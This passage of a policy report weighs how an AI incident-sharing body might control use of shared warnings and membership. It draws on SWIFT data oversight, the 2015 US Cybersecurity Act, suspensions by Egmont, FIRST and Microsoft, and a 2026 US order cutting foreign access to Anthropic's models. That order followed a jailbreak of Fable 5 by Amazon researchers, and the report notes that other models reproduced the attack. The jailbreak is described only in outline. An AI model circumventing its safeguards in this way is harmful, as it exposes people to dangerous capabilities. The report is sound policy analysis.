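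The ban on data mining prevents the analyst from searching the database for everyone whose payments resemble those of a known terrorist. An AI body could not copy this rule, because the useful search in the GTG-1002 case would have been for a pattern of requests among accounts that nobody suspected yet. A use restriction for AI would have to allow pattern searches and control them in another way, such as by confining each developer to its own logs.

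### Europol's check

Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, a panel drawn from national data protection authorities, inspected Europol's work in November 2010 and published critical findings the following March. The four requests it examined were almost identical and asked for broad types of data in abstract terms, yet Europol had approved them all. American officials had persuaded some of Europol's staff with spoken explanations, and the inspectors could not audit the decisions because they did not know what the officials had said. A critic quoted in EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* accused Europol of "rubberstamping". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed bulk transfers anyway. The panel recommended including more request-specific detail in each request, according to EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*.

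The second year's inspection exposed a more basic problem, which was that Europol had to decide whether an order was as narrow as possible without knowing how much data it would bring in. Statewatch's *EU-USA* quotes the panel's public statement that Europol does not see the SWIFT data or "know the amount of data actually transferred". The Treasury still refuses to publish volumes, arguing that terrorists could work out which regions and message types it collects and avoid them. That is a fair reason to withhold the figures from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from Europol, which checks the orders.

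The first inspection improved the paperwork. The documents supporting an order grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012, and the order of December 2018 ran to 157. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which had taken over supervision of Europol, inspected the process in February 2019. It thought that Europol's staff managed the verification well and paid close attention to detail (EDPS, 2019). But the documents had become too long, little changed from one month's order to the next, and nothing marked the changes, so Europol could overlook important new information.

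The inspectors also found that Europol took the Treasury's word on a central point, which countries and message types the Treasury needs. The Treasury decides this by analysing its data each year, and Europol relied on the results without seeing the analysis. No one verified that Europol and SWIFT had received the same order. In theory, Europol could have approved one document while SWIFT acted on another. EDPS did not suggest that this had happened, but it did suggest that only trust in the Treasury prevented it.

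The Treasury told reviewers in 2022 that Europol had never found an order in breach of the conditions. The orders may have been good, and Europol had helped to improve them by commenting on drafts and asking for more information. But Europol may also have had little reason to refuse, because it checks orders that produce information it wants. The European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) reports that almost half of the leads from all searches went to Europol and EU countries. The Commission defends the choice of Europol by pointing out that a police agency has the knowledge to judge whether a terrorism analysis is sound, which a privacy regulator may lack. An AI body would face the same trade-off if it asked an intelligence service to approve requests for developers' logs and then gave that service the results.

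### What the overseers counted

The overseers have a better record of saying no. They checked every search in both of the review periods below.

| | January 2016 to November 2018 | December 2018 to November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches checked | 39,020 | 29,807 |
| Searches queried | 645 (1.7%) | 697 (2.3%) |
| Searches blocked | 53 (0.14%) | 114 (0.38%) |

The share of searches blocked almost tripled. Analysts may have become less careful or overseers stricter, but the totals do not show which. In both periods, overseers blocked searches because the terms were too broad, which is closer to carelessness than to misuse. The figures therefore do not show how often analysts tried to search for an improper reason, though analysts who are being watched would probably not try.

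The terrorism-only rule also applied to European police. They and Europol sent the Treasury 508 search requests in the later period. The Treasury did not process 44 of them because those requests lacked enough evidence of a link to terrorism. This is good evidence that the Treasury enforced the purpose test, since it had no obvious interest in refusing its partners' requests.

The joint review team's own inspection adds less evidence. It examined 20 of the 29,807 searches and found no breach, but if one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have shown no breach about one time in eight. The team's members also signed non-disclosure agreements, could not see some classified details of the sampled searches, and let the Treasury check the report for secrets before publication. The team says these restrictions did not hamper its work. An American watchdog, the Privacy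 and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, finished its own review in November 2020. Its chairman called the programme thoughtfully designed, but the Board also recommended detailed written guidance for the people who use it.

Anyone can ask, through a European data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights. Nobody did so in the later period, but that doesn't show whether the Treasury respected those rights, because people cannot easily complain about a search they never hear of. The European Commission suggested that the Treasury find a way to test the procedure without waiting for a real request.

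Watching every search is practical because there are few of them. In the later period analysts ran an average of 828 searches a month, or about 40 per working day, all in one database that the agreement keeps separate from every other. The body could not handle most AI warnings this way, because a developer needs its own copy of a warning to protect its model. For the most sensitive files, such as a complete jailbreak or the details that identify an attacker's accounts, the body could keep the only copy and let members search it under supervision. The body would have to pay several overseers, and the process would delay members by up to a day.

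### Where the oversight stops

Under Article 7 of the agreement, the terrorism-only rule still applies when leads from the searches are shared with police and counter-terrorism agencies. Recipients may use a lead to look for evidence but may not present it in court. If a lead concerns an EU citizen or resident, the Treasury needs the consent of that person's country before sharing it with a country outside the EU, unless the Treasury and the person's country already have a standing arrangement or there is an immediate and serious threat. This is a form of originator control, although the consent comes from the person's government rather than from SWIFT, which supplied the data.

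No one monitors the recipients of leads the way the overseers monitor the analysts. The Treasury told the reviewers that it "does not and could not track" where authorities had used its leads to gather evidence for a trial. It added that reports to foreign agencies generally do not mention that the information came from the programme, though reports to Europol do. A foreign detective might therefore know that a tip is for counter-terrorism only, without knowing which agreement imposes that limit or whom a breach would concern. If the detective used the tip in a tax case, the Treasury would probably never find out.

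The agreement also covers only one route to the data. In 2013, press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed US surveillance programmes, claimed that the National Security Agency had access to SWIFT's network by other means. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission kept it in force after the Treasury gave assurances. For the 2022 review, the Treasury repeated that it had collected no messages from SWIFT in the EU since August 2010 except as the agreement allows. That assurance covers only the Treasury's own collection. The overseers monitor the Treasury's database, so they could not detect an intelligence agency reading the same messages elsewhere.

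If one side breaks the agreement, the other can suspend it at once. Suspension is a powerful sanction but poorly suited to a small breach, because it would also cut European police off from the leads. The Treasury has milder penalties for individual analysts, from compulsory retraining to loss of access and disciplinary proceedings.

### What officials may do under the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 takes a different approach. It lets information travel widely and relies on rules about use to follow it. (The Act shares its initials with CISA, the agency that runs much of the sharing.)

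Section 102 defines a "cybersecurity purpose" as protecting an information system, or information that is on it or passing through it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. Companies may share threat indicators with one another and with the government for that purpose. Once an indicator reaches the federal government, Section 105 allows officials to use it "solely" for:

- a cybersecurity purpose;
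- identifying a cybersecurity threat, including its source, or a security vulnerability;
- preventing or responding to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism;
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting a serious threat to a child; and
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from those specific threats of harm, along with certain offences of fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

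Despite the word "solely", the last three items don't have to involve protecting computers. Suppose a bank reports the address of a server that criminals use to steal customers' passwords. The FBI can use the address to trace the thieves, which is a cybersecurity purpose. If the server's owner also turns out to sell stolen engineering designs, the FBI can use the same report to prosecute him for that. The Act also doesn't set a minimum amount for "serious economic harm", so officials decide what counts.

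There are good reasons for each of these uses. Few people would want an agent who finds evidence of a planned murder to ignore it because it arrived in a report about malware. But each added use gives an agency another lawful reason to keep and search the information, and a company that reports a break-in cannot choose which reasons will apply. The drafters of the bank-transfer agreement faced the same pressure to add uses, since payment records would also help to catch drug traffickers and tax evaders, but they left those uses out.

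The Act is stricter about regulators. Federal, state, tribal and local governments may not use an indicator provided under the Act to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement action. The exception is that agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity may use indicators to inform new rules for information systems. If such an agency receives 50 reports of the same weak login system, it may write a rule requiring a stronger one, but it may not use a report to fine the company that sent it. It can still pursue that company with facts it obtains another way. This distinction would suit an AI body well because it lets regulators learn from incident reports without using them to punish the companies that send them.

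Before a company shares an indicator under the Act, it must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat, or use software configured to do so. This duty covers only what the company knows at the time to be personal information about a specific individual, which gives it little reason to look hard. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their systems and sharing indicators if they do so as it requires. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, but the Act does not permit them to fix prices, divide up markets or exchange customer lists and plans for future competition. Frontier developers would need to be careful not to share such plans when they warn one another about unreleased models.

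For AI warnings, the larger difficulty is that a cybersecurity threat under the Act must endanger an information system or the information on it. The GTG-1002 break-ins easily qualify. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen probably doesn't, because it endangers people while the developer's computers work normally. The definition also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so it might not cover some complaints about distillation. A developer's lawyers would have to decide which cases qualify before anyone sent a warning.

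### What the inspectors general found

The Act requires seven inspectors general to report jointly every two years. Their public reports have generally found the agencies' sharing policies and procedures sufficient. This is only mildly reassuring, because a policy describes what officials are supposed to do. To know whether an agent used an indicator for a forbidden purpose, an auditor would have to trace the indicator through the agent's files. The Act has no equivalent of the overseers who check each search of the bank data.

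The audits reveal more about how much companies and agencies share. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system passes cyber-threat indicators between computers at high speed. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that most of the indicators lacked context to help recipients decide what to do. The same office's *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) found that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators shared dropped by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The report attributed the decline partly to a federal agency that stopped contributing over security concerns, and it criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep data suppliers.

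The Act's protections were fully in force throughout those two years. Legal protection may be necessary for sharing, as companies say, but it was not enough to keep up the volume of sharing through this system. Companies may still have warned one another through ISACs, telephone calls and private contracts, which the automated system does not count. The fall does show how much a single contributor can matter. An AI body with five or six frontier developers as its main suppliers would be even more exposed if one of them left.

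### Two lapses and little data

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. A government shutdown began the next day, and the Act lapsed until 12 November. It lapsed again early in 2026, until Congress extended it to the end of September, as Federal News Network reports. In principle, these lapses were a natural experiment. If companies share because the law protects them, sharing should have fallen during each lapse and recovered afterwards.

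The public argument has relied on predictions rather than measurements. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports warnings from industry groups and federal officials that a lapse "could discourage" companies from sharing. In November 2026, 35 business associations told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty. The Act had already lapsed twice, but accounts of their letter mention no count of warnings delayed or withheld during either lapse. The claim is plausible because lawyers will tell clients to be careful once a protection expires. But the associations also want the liability protection for its own sake, so their confidence is not independent evidence.

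Even a careful count from the first lapse would be hard to interpret. The shutdown sent much of CISA's staff home, leaving fewer people to receive or answer reports, so a drop in sharing with the government could have come from the staff shortage as easily as from companies' legal concerns. The Act also still protects information that companies shared before it expired, which reduced the risk of leaving old arrangements alone. A permanent expiry would give companies a reason to rewrite their contracts, but many presumably saw no point in doing so during the first lapse because they expected Congress to restore the law within weeks.

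A better test would measure sharing between private companies, which did not depend on CISA's staff. An ISAC could compare the number of warnings its members sent each week before, during and after the lapse, separating members whose contracts already protected them from those who relied on the Act. If only the second group sent fewer warnings during the lapse, the loss of legal protection would be the likely cause. Even then, a six-week lapse would be weak evidence of what companies would do after a year without protection.

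### Renewal, and who has to act

As of late November 2026, the Act was due to expire again on 11 December. Its latest extension came in a stopgap spending bill at the start of September. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told The IT Nerd that such short renewals are counterproductive. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) noted that a new report on AI and cybersecurity from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, recorded experts' wish for a long-term renewal without mentioning the lapses or the approaching deadline.

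The House's annual defence bill contains a longer-term solution. MeriTalk reports that Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. It would also require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time. As described, these changes would help defenders who use AI against hackers, but would not obviously cover the dangerous capabilities and near misses that an AI incident body also needs to hear about. Banks and utilities are among the industries pressing for the provision (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

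The defence bill's troubles have little to do with information sharing. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A week earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed by 50 to 46, when Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's total cost. If the bill stalls, Congress could extend the Act for a few more months in another spending bill. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a stopgap into January or March 2027 as one likely outcome for the expiring programmes.

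One objection does concern the Act itself. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal while he seeks free speech protections, a demand connected with the dispute over the government's dealings with social media companies. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes action protected by the First Amendment. Paul's supporters could reply that officials apply that definition themselves and no outsider checks each case. The audits partly support that reply, but they do not show that officials have used indicators against anyone's speech.

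While Paul holds out, everyone who relies on the Act has to wait, including the managers of Gold Eagle. The bank-transfer agreement avoids this problem by renewing itself annually after its first five years unless one side gives six months' notice. If either side ends it, the Treasury must keep applying the safeguards to the data it already holds. The founders of an AI body could adopt both provisions. With automatic renewal, members lose a regular occasion to reconsider a mandate that has drifted, but they could schedule reviews without making the arrangement expire whenever one runs late.

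## Who may join and who is suspended: four membership records

A sharing body can rarely fine a member for misusing a warning, but it can always stop sending that member warnings. Suspension needs no court and can take effect the same day, so an AI body would probably use it before any other sanction. The Egmont Group, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), Microsoft and the US government have all cut off members this way. They accused some of leaking secrets and excluded others because of their nationality or home country, regardless of their conduct.

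### Nigeria and the Egmont Group

Most countries have a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, analyses them and passes the useful ones to the police. The Egmont Group connects these units so they can exchange information across borders. A leak could warn a money launderer that his bank has noticed him, or harm an innocent customer, so the units need much the same reassurance as AI developers before they share information.

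The Egmont Group requires its members to be "autonomous and operationally independent", free from undue influence by politicians, governments or industry. It also applies a form of originator control, under which a unit that receives information from abroad needs the sender's consent to put it to a new use or pass it on. Without independence, the consent rule would do little to protect information, because a unit whose director answers to a police chief will find it hard to refuse the chief a file, even if it has promised a foreign partner not to share it.

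Nigeria set up its unit in 2004 inside the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), which investigates corruption and fraud. The group accepted this at first but raised concerns about the unit's autonomy in 2013, according to an article on Mondaq. In July 2017 the heads of the member units met in Macao and suspended Nigeria by consensus. Egmont Group's *2017 Macao* (2017), the official statement from that meeting, says that Nigeria had repeatedly failed to address concerns about how it protected confidential information, including information from other countries, and that its unit's independence from the EFCC was unclear. Nairametrics' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018) describes the first complaint more bluntly, as constant leaks of sensitive intelligence to the media.

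Suspension excluded Nigeria from all the group's events and activities. Nigeria's government had strong reasons to care. TheCable's *Buhari's anti-graft war suffers massive setback* credits membership with removing Nigerian banks from an international blacklist that had cut them off from foreign banks and denied Nigerians foreign credit cards. TheCable also reported that, the month after the suspension, the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the world's anti-money-laundering standards, wrote to Nigeria's attorney general expressing "serious concern" at the reasons for it. The group had also threatened to expel Nigeria by January 2018.

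The EFCC formed a committee to fix the problem. Its tasks, listed in the EFCC's *Magu Inaugurates Committee to Reposition NFIU*, included the unit's funding, careers for its staff, a protocol for confidential information and an amendment to the law. The amendment was to describe the unit as "an autonomous unit under EFCC", which suggests that the EFCC hoped to satisfy the group while keeping control of the unit.

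Nigeria changed its law, and in September 2018 the heads of the units restored its full rights, about fourteen months after suspending it. At the same meeting they suspended El Salvador's unit for a continuing lack of independence, according to Egmont Group's *2018 Sydney Australia* (2018). So the group applied the independence rule to more than one country, and Nigeria's return shows that suspension can make a government act when four years of complaints had not. Nigeria's return is weaker evidence that suspension stops leaks, because the 2018 statement cites legislative changes, and a new law does not show that a unit's staff have stopped talking to journalists.

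The group has also used a lighter sanction. It cut off Colombia's unit from the secure network that its 177 members use to exchange information, after what it called the "unauthorised disclosure" of information that another member had supplied. This stops new secrets from reaching the unit without deciding whether it stays a member.

An AI body could copy the procedure more easily than the pressure it put on Nigeria. Suspension threatened the standing of Nigeria's banks abroad, whereas a suspended AI developer would lose some warnings but keep its customers. Consensus would also work differently in a small body. Among well over a hundred units, few have anything to gain from Nigeria's absence, but if six frontier developers voted on suspending one of them, the other five would be competitors who could gain from its absence.

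### Huawei and the incident response forum

FIRST, which maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, is an American non-profit whose members are teams that deal with computer break-ins. New teams join when existing ones sponsor them. By 2019 it had 492 teams in 92 countries, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. Its members included Google, Apple, Cisco and the Chinese company Alibaba (TechNode, 2019).

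In September of that year FIRST suspended Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. A memo to members seen by the Wall Street Journal attributed the decision to legal advice about changes to US export rules the month before, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*. FIRST did not accuse Huawei of misusing anything. The United States had put Huawei on its list of restricted companies that May, and privately sharing technical information with a listed company could count as an export. Alibaba was not on the list, so the suspension was not a ban on Chinese members.

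FIRST said it would work with Huawei and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, to address any concerns. It is unclear whether those talks led to Huawei's reinstatement. Huawei could do little by itself, because the obstacle was a government rule that FIRST had no power to waive.

Huawei's customers probably had more to lose than Huawei. TechNode pointed out that the suspension could put a vast number of users at risk, since members warn each other about threats. Many of those users are in countries friendly to the United States. All three of South Korea's mobile operators reportedly have Huawei equipment in their fixed-line networks, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각*. If a FIRST member discovers an attack on that equipment and cannot tell Huawei, the Korean networks stay exposed for longer.

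The founders of an AI body could try to avoid this by basing it outside the United States. That would protect its staff from some American rules, but most frontier developers are American companies, and US export law would still restrict what they could send to the other members.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft gives selected security companies advance details of flaws in its products through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), so that antivirus and firewall products can block attacks as soon as a flaw becomes public. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the details two weeks before Microsoft releases its monthly patches, according to a Register report quoted on Slashdot. They therefore know how to break into affected computers before a patch is available.

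Code showing how to attack a serious flaw in every version of Windows leaked in 2012. OODA Loop's *Microsoft kicks Chinese company out of vulnerability sharing program* records that Microsoft removed a Chinese security company from the programme for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. This is the simplest of the exclusions. Microsoft concluded that a member had broken a promise, and because the contract and the secrets were Microsoft's own, it could remove the member without persuading anybody else.

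Later leaks were harder to attribute. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, says Microsoft reportedly suspected another Chinese participant of using the programme to learn about flaws in its Exchange email software. Hackers used those flaws in 2021 to break into tens of thousands of organisations. After hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software in July 2025, the company investigated whether the programme had leaked again.

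This time Microsoft changed the rule for a whole class of participants. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft limited access in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which include China. Instead of working attack code ahead of the patches, companies there now get a general written description. SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* reports that Microsoft gave no details of its investigation and did not name the companies it had restricted.

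The new rule is more practical because Microsoft no longer has to prove who leaked. It also addresses a danger that a non-disclosure agreement cannot remove. A company may promise secrecy in good faith, but if its home country's law requires it to tell the government, it has to break either the promise or the law. But an honest Chinese security company now loses the same access as a dishonest one, and can regain it only if Beijing changes the law or the company moves to another country.

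An AI body that borrowed Microsoft's wording might exclude more members than it intended. The Super Intelligence Force wants American developers to report incidents at once. Anthropic had already gone further in the summer, promising in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to give it threat intelligence before publication. These reports cover a developer's own models and are mostly voluntary so far, whereas China's rule is a legal duty. Still, a Chinese or European member would have reason to ask whether a warning it sent to an American developer would reach the National Security Agency. The body would need a narrower test, such as whether a member's government can demand other members' warnings.

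### The order on Mythos and Fable

The most abrupt exclusion came from a government and concerned an AI model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through Project Glasswing, the company gives vetted organisations access so they can find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, for the general public. Much like MAPP, Glasswing gives its members early knowledge of software weaknesses, though it shares a tool rather than warnings.

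On 3 June 2026 South Korea's science ministry announced that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), a public body, had joined. The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* cites an earlier Financial Times report that Anthropic would extend access to about 150 organisations, including Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, in more than 15 countries.

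The expansion damaged the US government's trust in Anthropic. According to the Washington Post, as summarised by the Korean news agency Newspim (2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that about 50 more already had access. Officials also noticed a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links with China. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, identifies the company as SK Telecom and says the White House told Anthropic to cut it off. Anthropic did so right away. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (James, 2026) places this days before the wider order.

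SK Telecom says the claim that it has links with China is completely untrue. The public evidence for the claim is thin. SK Telecom's parent group does a lot of business in China and held a stake in China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, until 2009. Korean reporters guessed that the Huawei equipment in SK Telecom's network might be the reason, but its two competitors reportedly have Huawei equipment too. None of this suggests that SK Telecom passed anything to anyone.

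#### The order and its legal basis

Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it on 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Mint's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

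Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

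The lawyers doubt that either power extends this far. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. The military-intelligence rule names specific countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

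If the government's reading stands, a department that treats a model's answers as an export might also treat a written description of how to unlock that model as an export. American developers would then need permission before they warned an AI sharing body's foreign members.

#### Who lost access

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American hospitals and banks.

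Nam (2026) reported in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* that KISA and Samsung lost their access too, barely a week after South Korea announced its place in the project. Nobody had accused either of misconduct. The science ministry could say only that it was verifying the facts and discussing possible responses.

Anthropic complied but argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It had a lot of money at stake in that argument. The government's reasons are harder to judge because it did not publish them. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) observed that almost everything known about the episode came second-hand, often from people with an interest in it. He also warned that decisions made by private letter can add up to a policy that nobody affected had a chance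 to comment on.

#### The way back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after a 19-day absence.

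Anthropic had by then trained a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what, if anything, the company had changed about access by foreign nationals. The order excluded people by nationality, yet the government appears to have lifted it because of a technical repair. If a better filter was enough, the department could have asked for one without excluding KISA.

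The foreign members of Glasswing waited longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the US government about them. According to a later Register article, reposted by SoylentNews, the government had since allowed some allies limited access to Mythos. By then South Korea was building its own security model, which it hoped to introduce by the end of 2026.

### Misconduct, nationality and law

| Case | Condition for access | Event | Who decided | Consequence | Route back |
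|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria's unit, Egmont Group, 2017 | Independence and confidentiality | Alleged leaks; control by the EFCC | Heads of member units, by consensus | Exclusion from all activities | New law; full rights from September 2018 |
| Huawei, FIRST, 2019 | Sponsorship by existing members | Change in US export rules | FIRST, on legal advice | Suspension of membership | Talks with US officials; outcome unclear |
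| Chinese partner, MAPP, 2012 | Non-disclosure agreement | Leak of attack code | Microsoft | Removal | None known |
| Firms under reporting laws, MAPP, 2025 | Non-disclosure agreement | Suspected leak | Microsoft | No early attack code | Change in home country's law |
| Foreign users of Mythos and Fable, 2026 | Vetting for Mythos; Fable open to the public | Reported jailbreak; distrust of Anthropic's vetting | US Commerce Department | Loss of access, in practice for everyone | Licence, until the order ended on 30 June |

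Exclusion for misconduct gives members a reason to behave. A security company that saw Microsoft remove a competitor in 2012 knew that it would be removed too if it leaked. Huawei's suspension gave other members no such reason, because Huawei had not broken any of FIRST's rules. Nigeria is an intermediate case, because part of the complaint concerned leaks and the rest concerned Nigerian law, which the unit's staff could not change. The sanction still worked because it also affected the government, which could change the law.

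This suggests that the effect of any membership rule depends on who would have to act before an excluded member could return. Suspension can change behaviour if that is the member or its government, but if it is a foreign government, suspension only keeps information away from the member. That may be worth doing, but the body should then judge the rule by the leaks it prevents and the defenders it leaves uninformed.

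Misconduct is a fairer ground but much harder to establish. Nigeria's alleged leaks appeared in newspapers, and the Windows code became public, but an intelligence service that quietly uses a warning leaves no such public evidence. If the body waits for proof, it will keep some members that are misusing its warnings. This is the best argument for considering the laws that bind a member as well as its conduct, though it is a poor argument for considering nationality. Microsoft could name the law that worried it, while the June order applied equally to a Canadian engineer in California and a Russian spy.

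### A small membership or a wide one

The first argument for a small membership is that every additional member adds some risk of a leak. Suppose that each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking something serious in a given year, independently of the others. With ten members, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent. With 177, the size of the Egmont Group, it is about 83 per cent. Real members differ in how likely they are to leak, and the least secure add the most risk. Glasswing's growth from 111 organisations to about 160 also shows how quickly the people in charge can lose track of who the members are.

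Hersman makes a stronger argument about what members could tell each other. She wants frontier developers and the US government to share classified information with each other, with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as the priority. A developer that does not know how real weapons programmes look for help has to base its safeguards on guesses. She argues that existing bodies lack the legal powers, secure computers and staff with security clearances needed for such exchanges. A body with Chinese members could hardly support these exchanges, since no American agency would put its best intelligence on a network that Beijing could read.

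Restricting membership does little harm in this field, because few organisations run a model that could help to design a pathogen, and so few need to know how somebody tried to misuse one. A software warning requires action from many more people, including the operators of every hospital and power station that uses the affected product.

The best evidence for a wide membership comes from Anthropic's tests after the June order. Every model it tested could reproduce the attack demonstration in Amazon's report, including older and smaller Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic wanted to show that its model was not unusual, but the result also means that fixing one model does little to protect people, since an attacker can switch to another. If a future warning concerns a serious danger, the body will want Moonshot to receive it too.

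Moonshot releases the weights of its Kimi models, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run the models. Such a developer needs warnings especially early because it cannot recall or repair copies already downloaded. It is also a less useful member in some respects, because it has fewer incidents to report when it cannot see what people do with those copies, and because users can remove the safeguards that a warning helped it build.

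Exclusion can also encourage countries to build their own alternatives. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that fears over access to foreign models accelerated Seoul's plans. South Korea was already funding domestic models, so the June order was not the only cause. Lim Jong-in of Korea University told Nam that replacing the leading models with domestic ones would be extremely difficult. But countries that no longer trust an American channel may send their warnings elsewhere, and an American body would then miss the attacks they see first.

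The founders could share different material with groups of different sizes. Microsoft's 2025 rule separates working attack code from a general description, and the Egmont Group separated Colombia's membership from its access to the network. An AI body could admit almost any developer that accepts its rules and send every member attackers' server addresses, fixes and outline descriptions of jailbreaks. Complete jailbreaks and anything about biological weapons would go only to members that can use the material for defence and whose governments cannot demand it. A suspended member could then lose access to the sensitive material first, and to everything else if the misconduct continued.

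This design depends on staff who would have to decide quickly what each group may see. A description may be too vague to help an honest developer and still tell a skilled attacker where to look. Members of the lower group would also know they were getting less, and might hold back their own best information in return.

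## Cases where information or a mandate went beyond its purpose

Members of a sharing body can lose control of the information they contribute in several ways. Another member may use it for its own ends, a national law may force a member to hand it over, or the body may gradually take on work that nobody mentioned when it was founded. Each calls for a different defence. Expulsion punishes a member that misused information, but it does little about a member that was obeying its national law, and it is no remedy when the body itself has expanded its work.

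Public reports of such failures cannot show how often they happen, because misuse that stays secret goes unreported and nobody counts the exchanges in which every recipient followed the rules. Journalists learned about American eavesdropping in Iraq, for example, because officials talked to them. The cases are more useful for showing how a limit fails and how much outsiders can prove afterwards.

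### American eavesdropping through UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts and equipment from governments, especially the United States. Iraq's presidential security services were helping to hide the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to listen to those services' radios, for example to learn where documents had been moved. The same radio traffic could also help someone locate Saddam Hussein, which was outside UNSCOM's mandate.

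On 6 January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he regarded as convincing evidence that UNSCOM inspectors had helped collect intelligence that Washington used to undermine the Iraqi government. The story relied on Annan's confidants, and the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999) rejected their description of his state of mind the same day.

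*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspections and denied that the aim was to overthrow Saddam. A Washington Post article from the next day, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, described nearly three years of intermittent American monitoring of coded Iraqi radio traffic.

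In a second report in March, Gellman (1999) wrote that US intelligence services had for three years placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. American technicians hid antennas in equipment they operated for the inspectors and picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The magazine stressed that this operation, unlike the radio monitoring, sought information unrelated to banned weapons.

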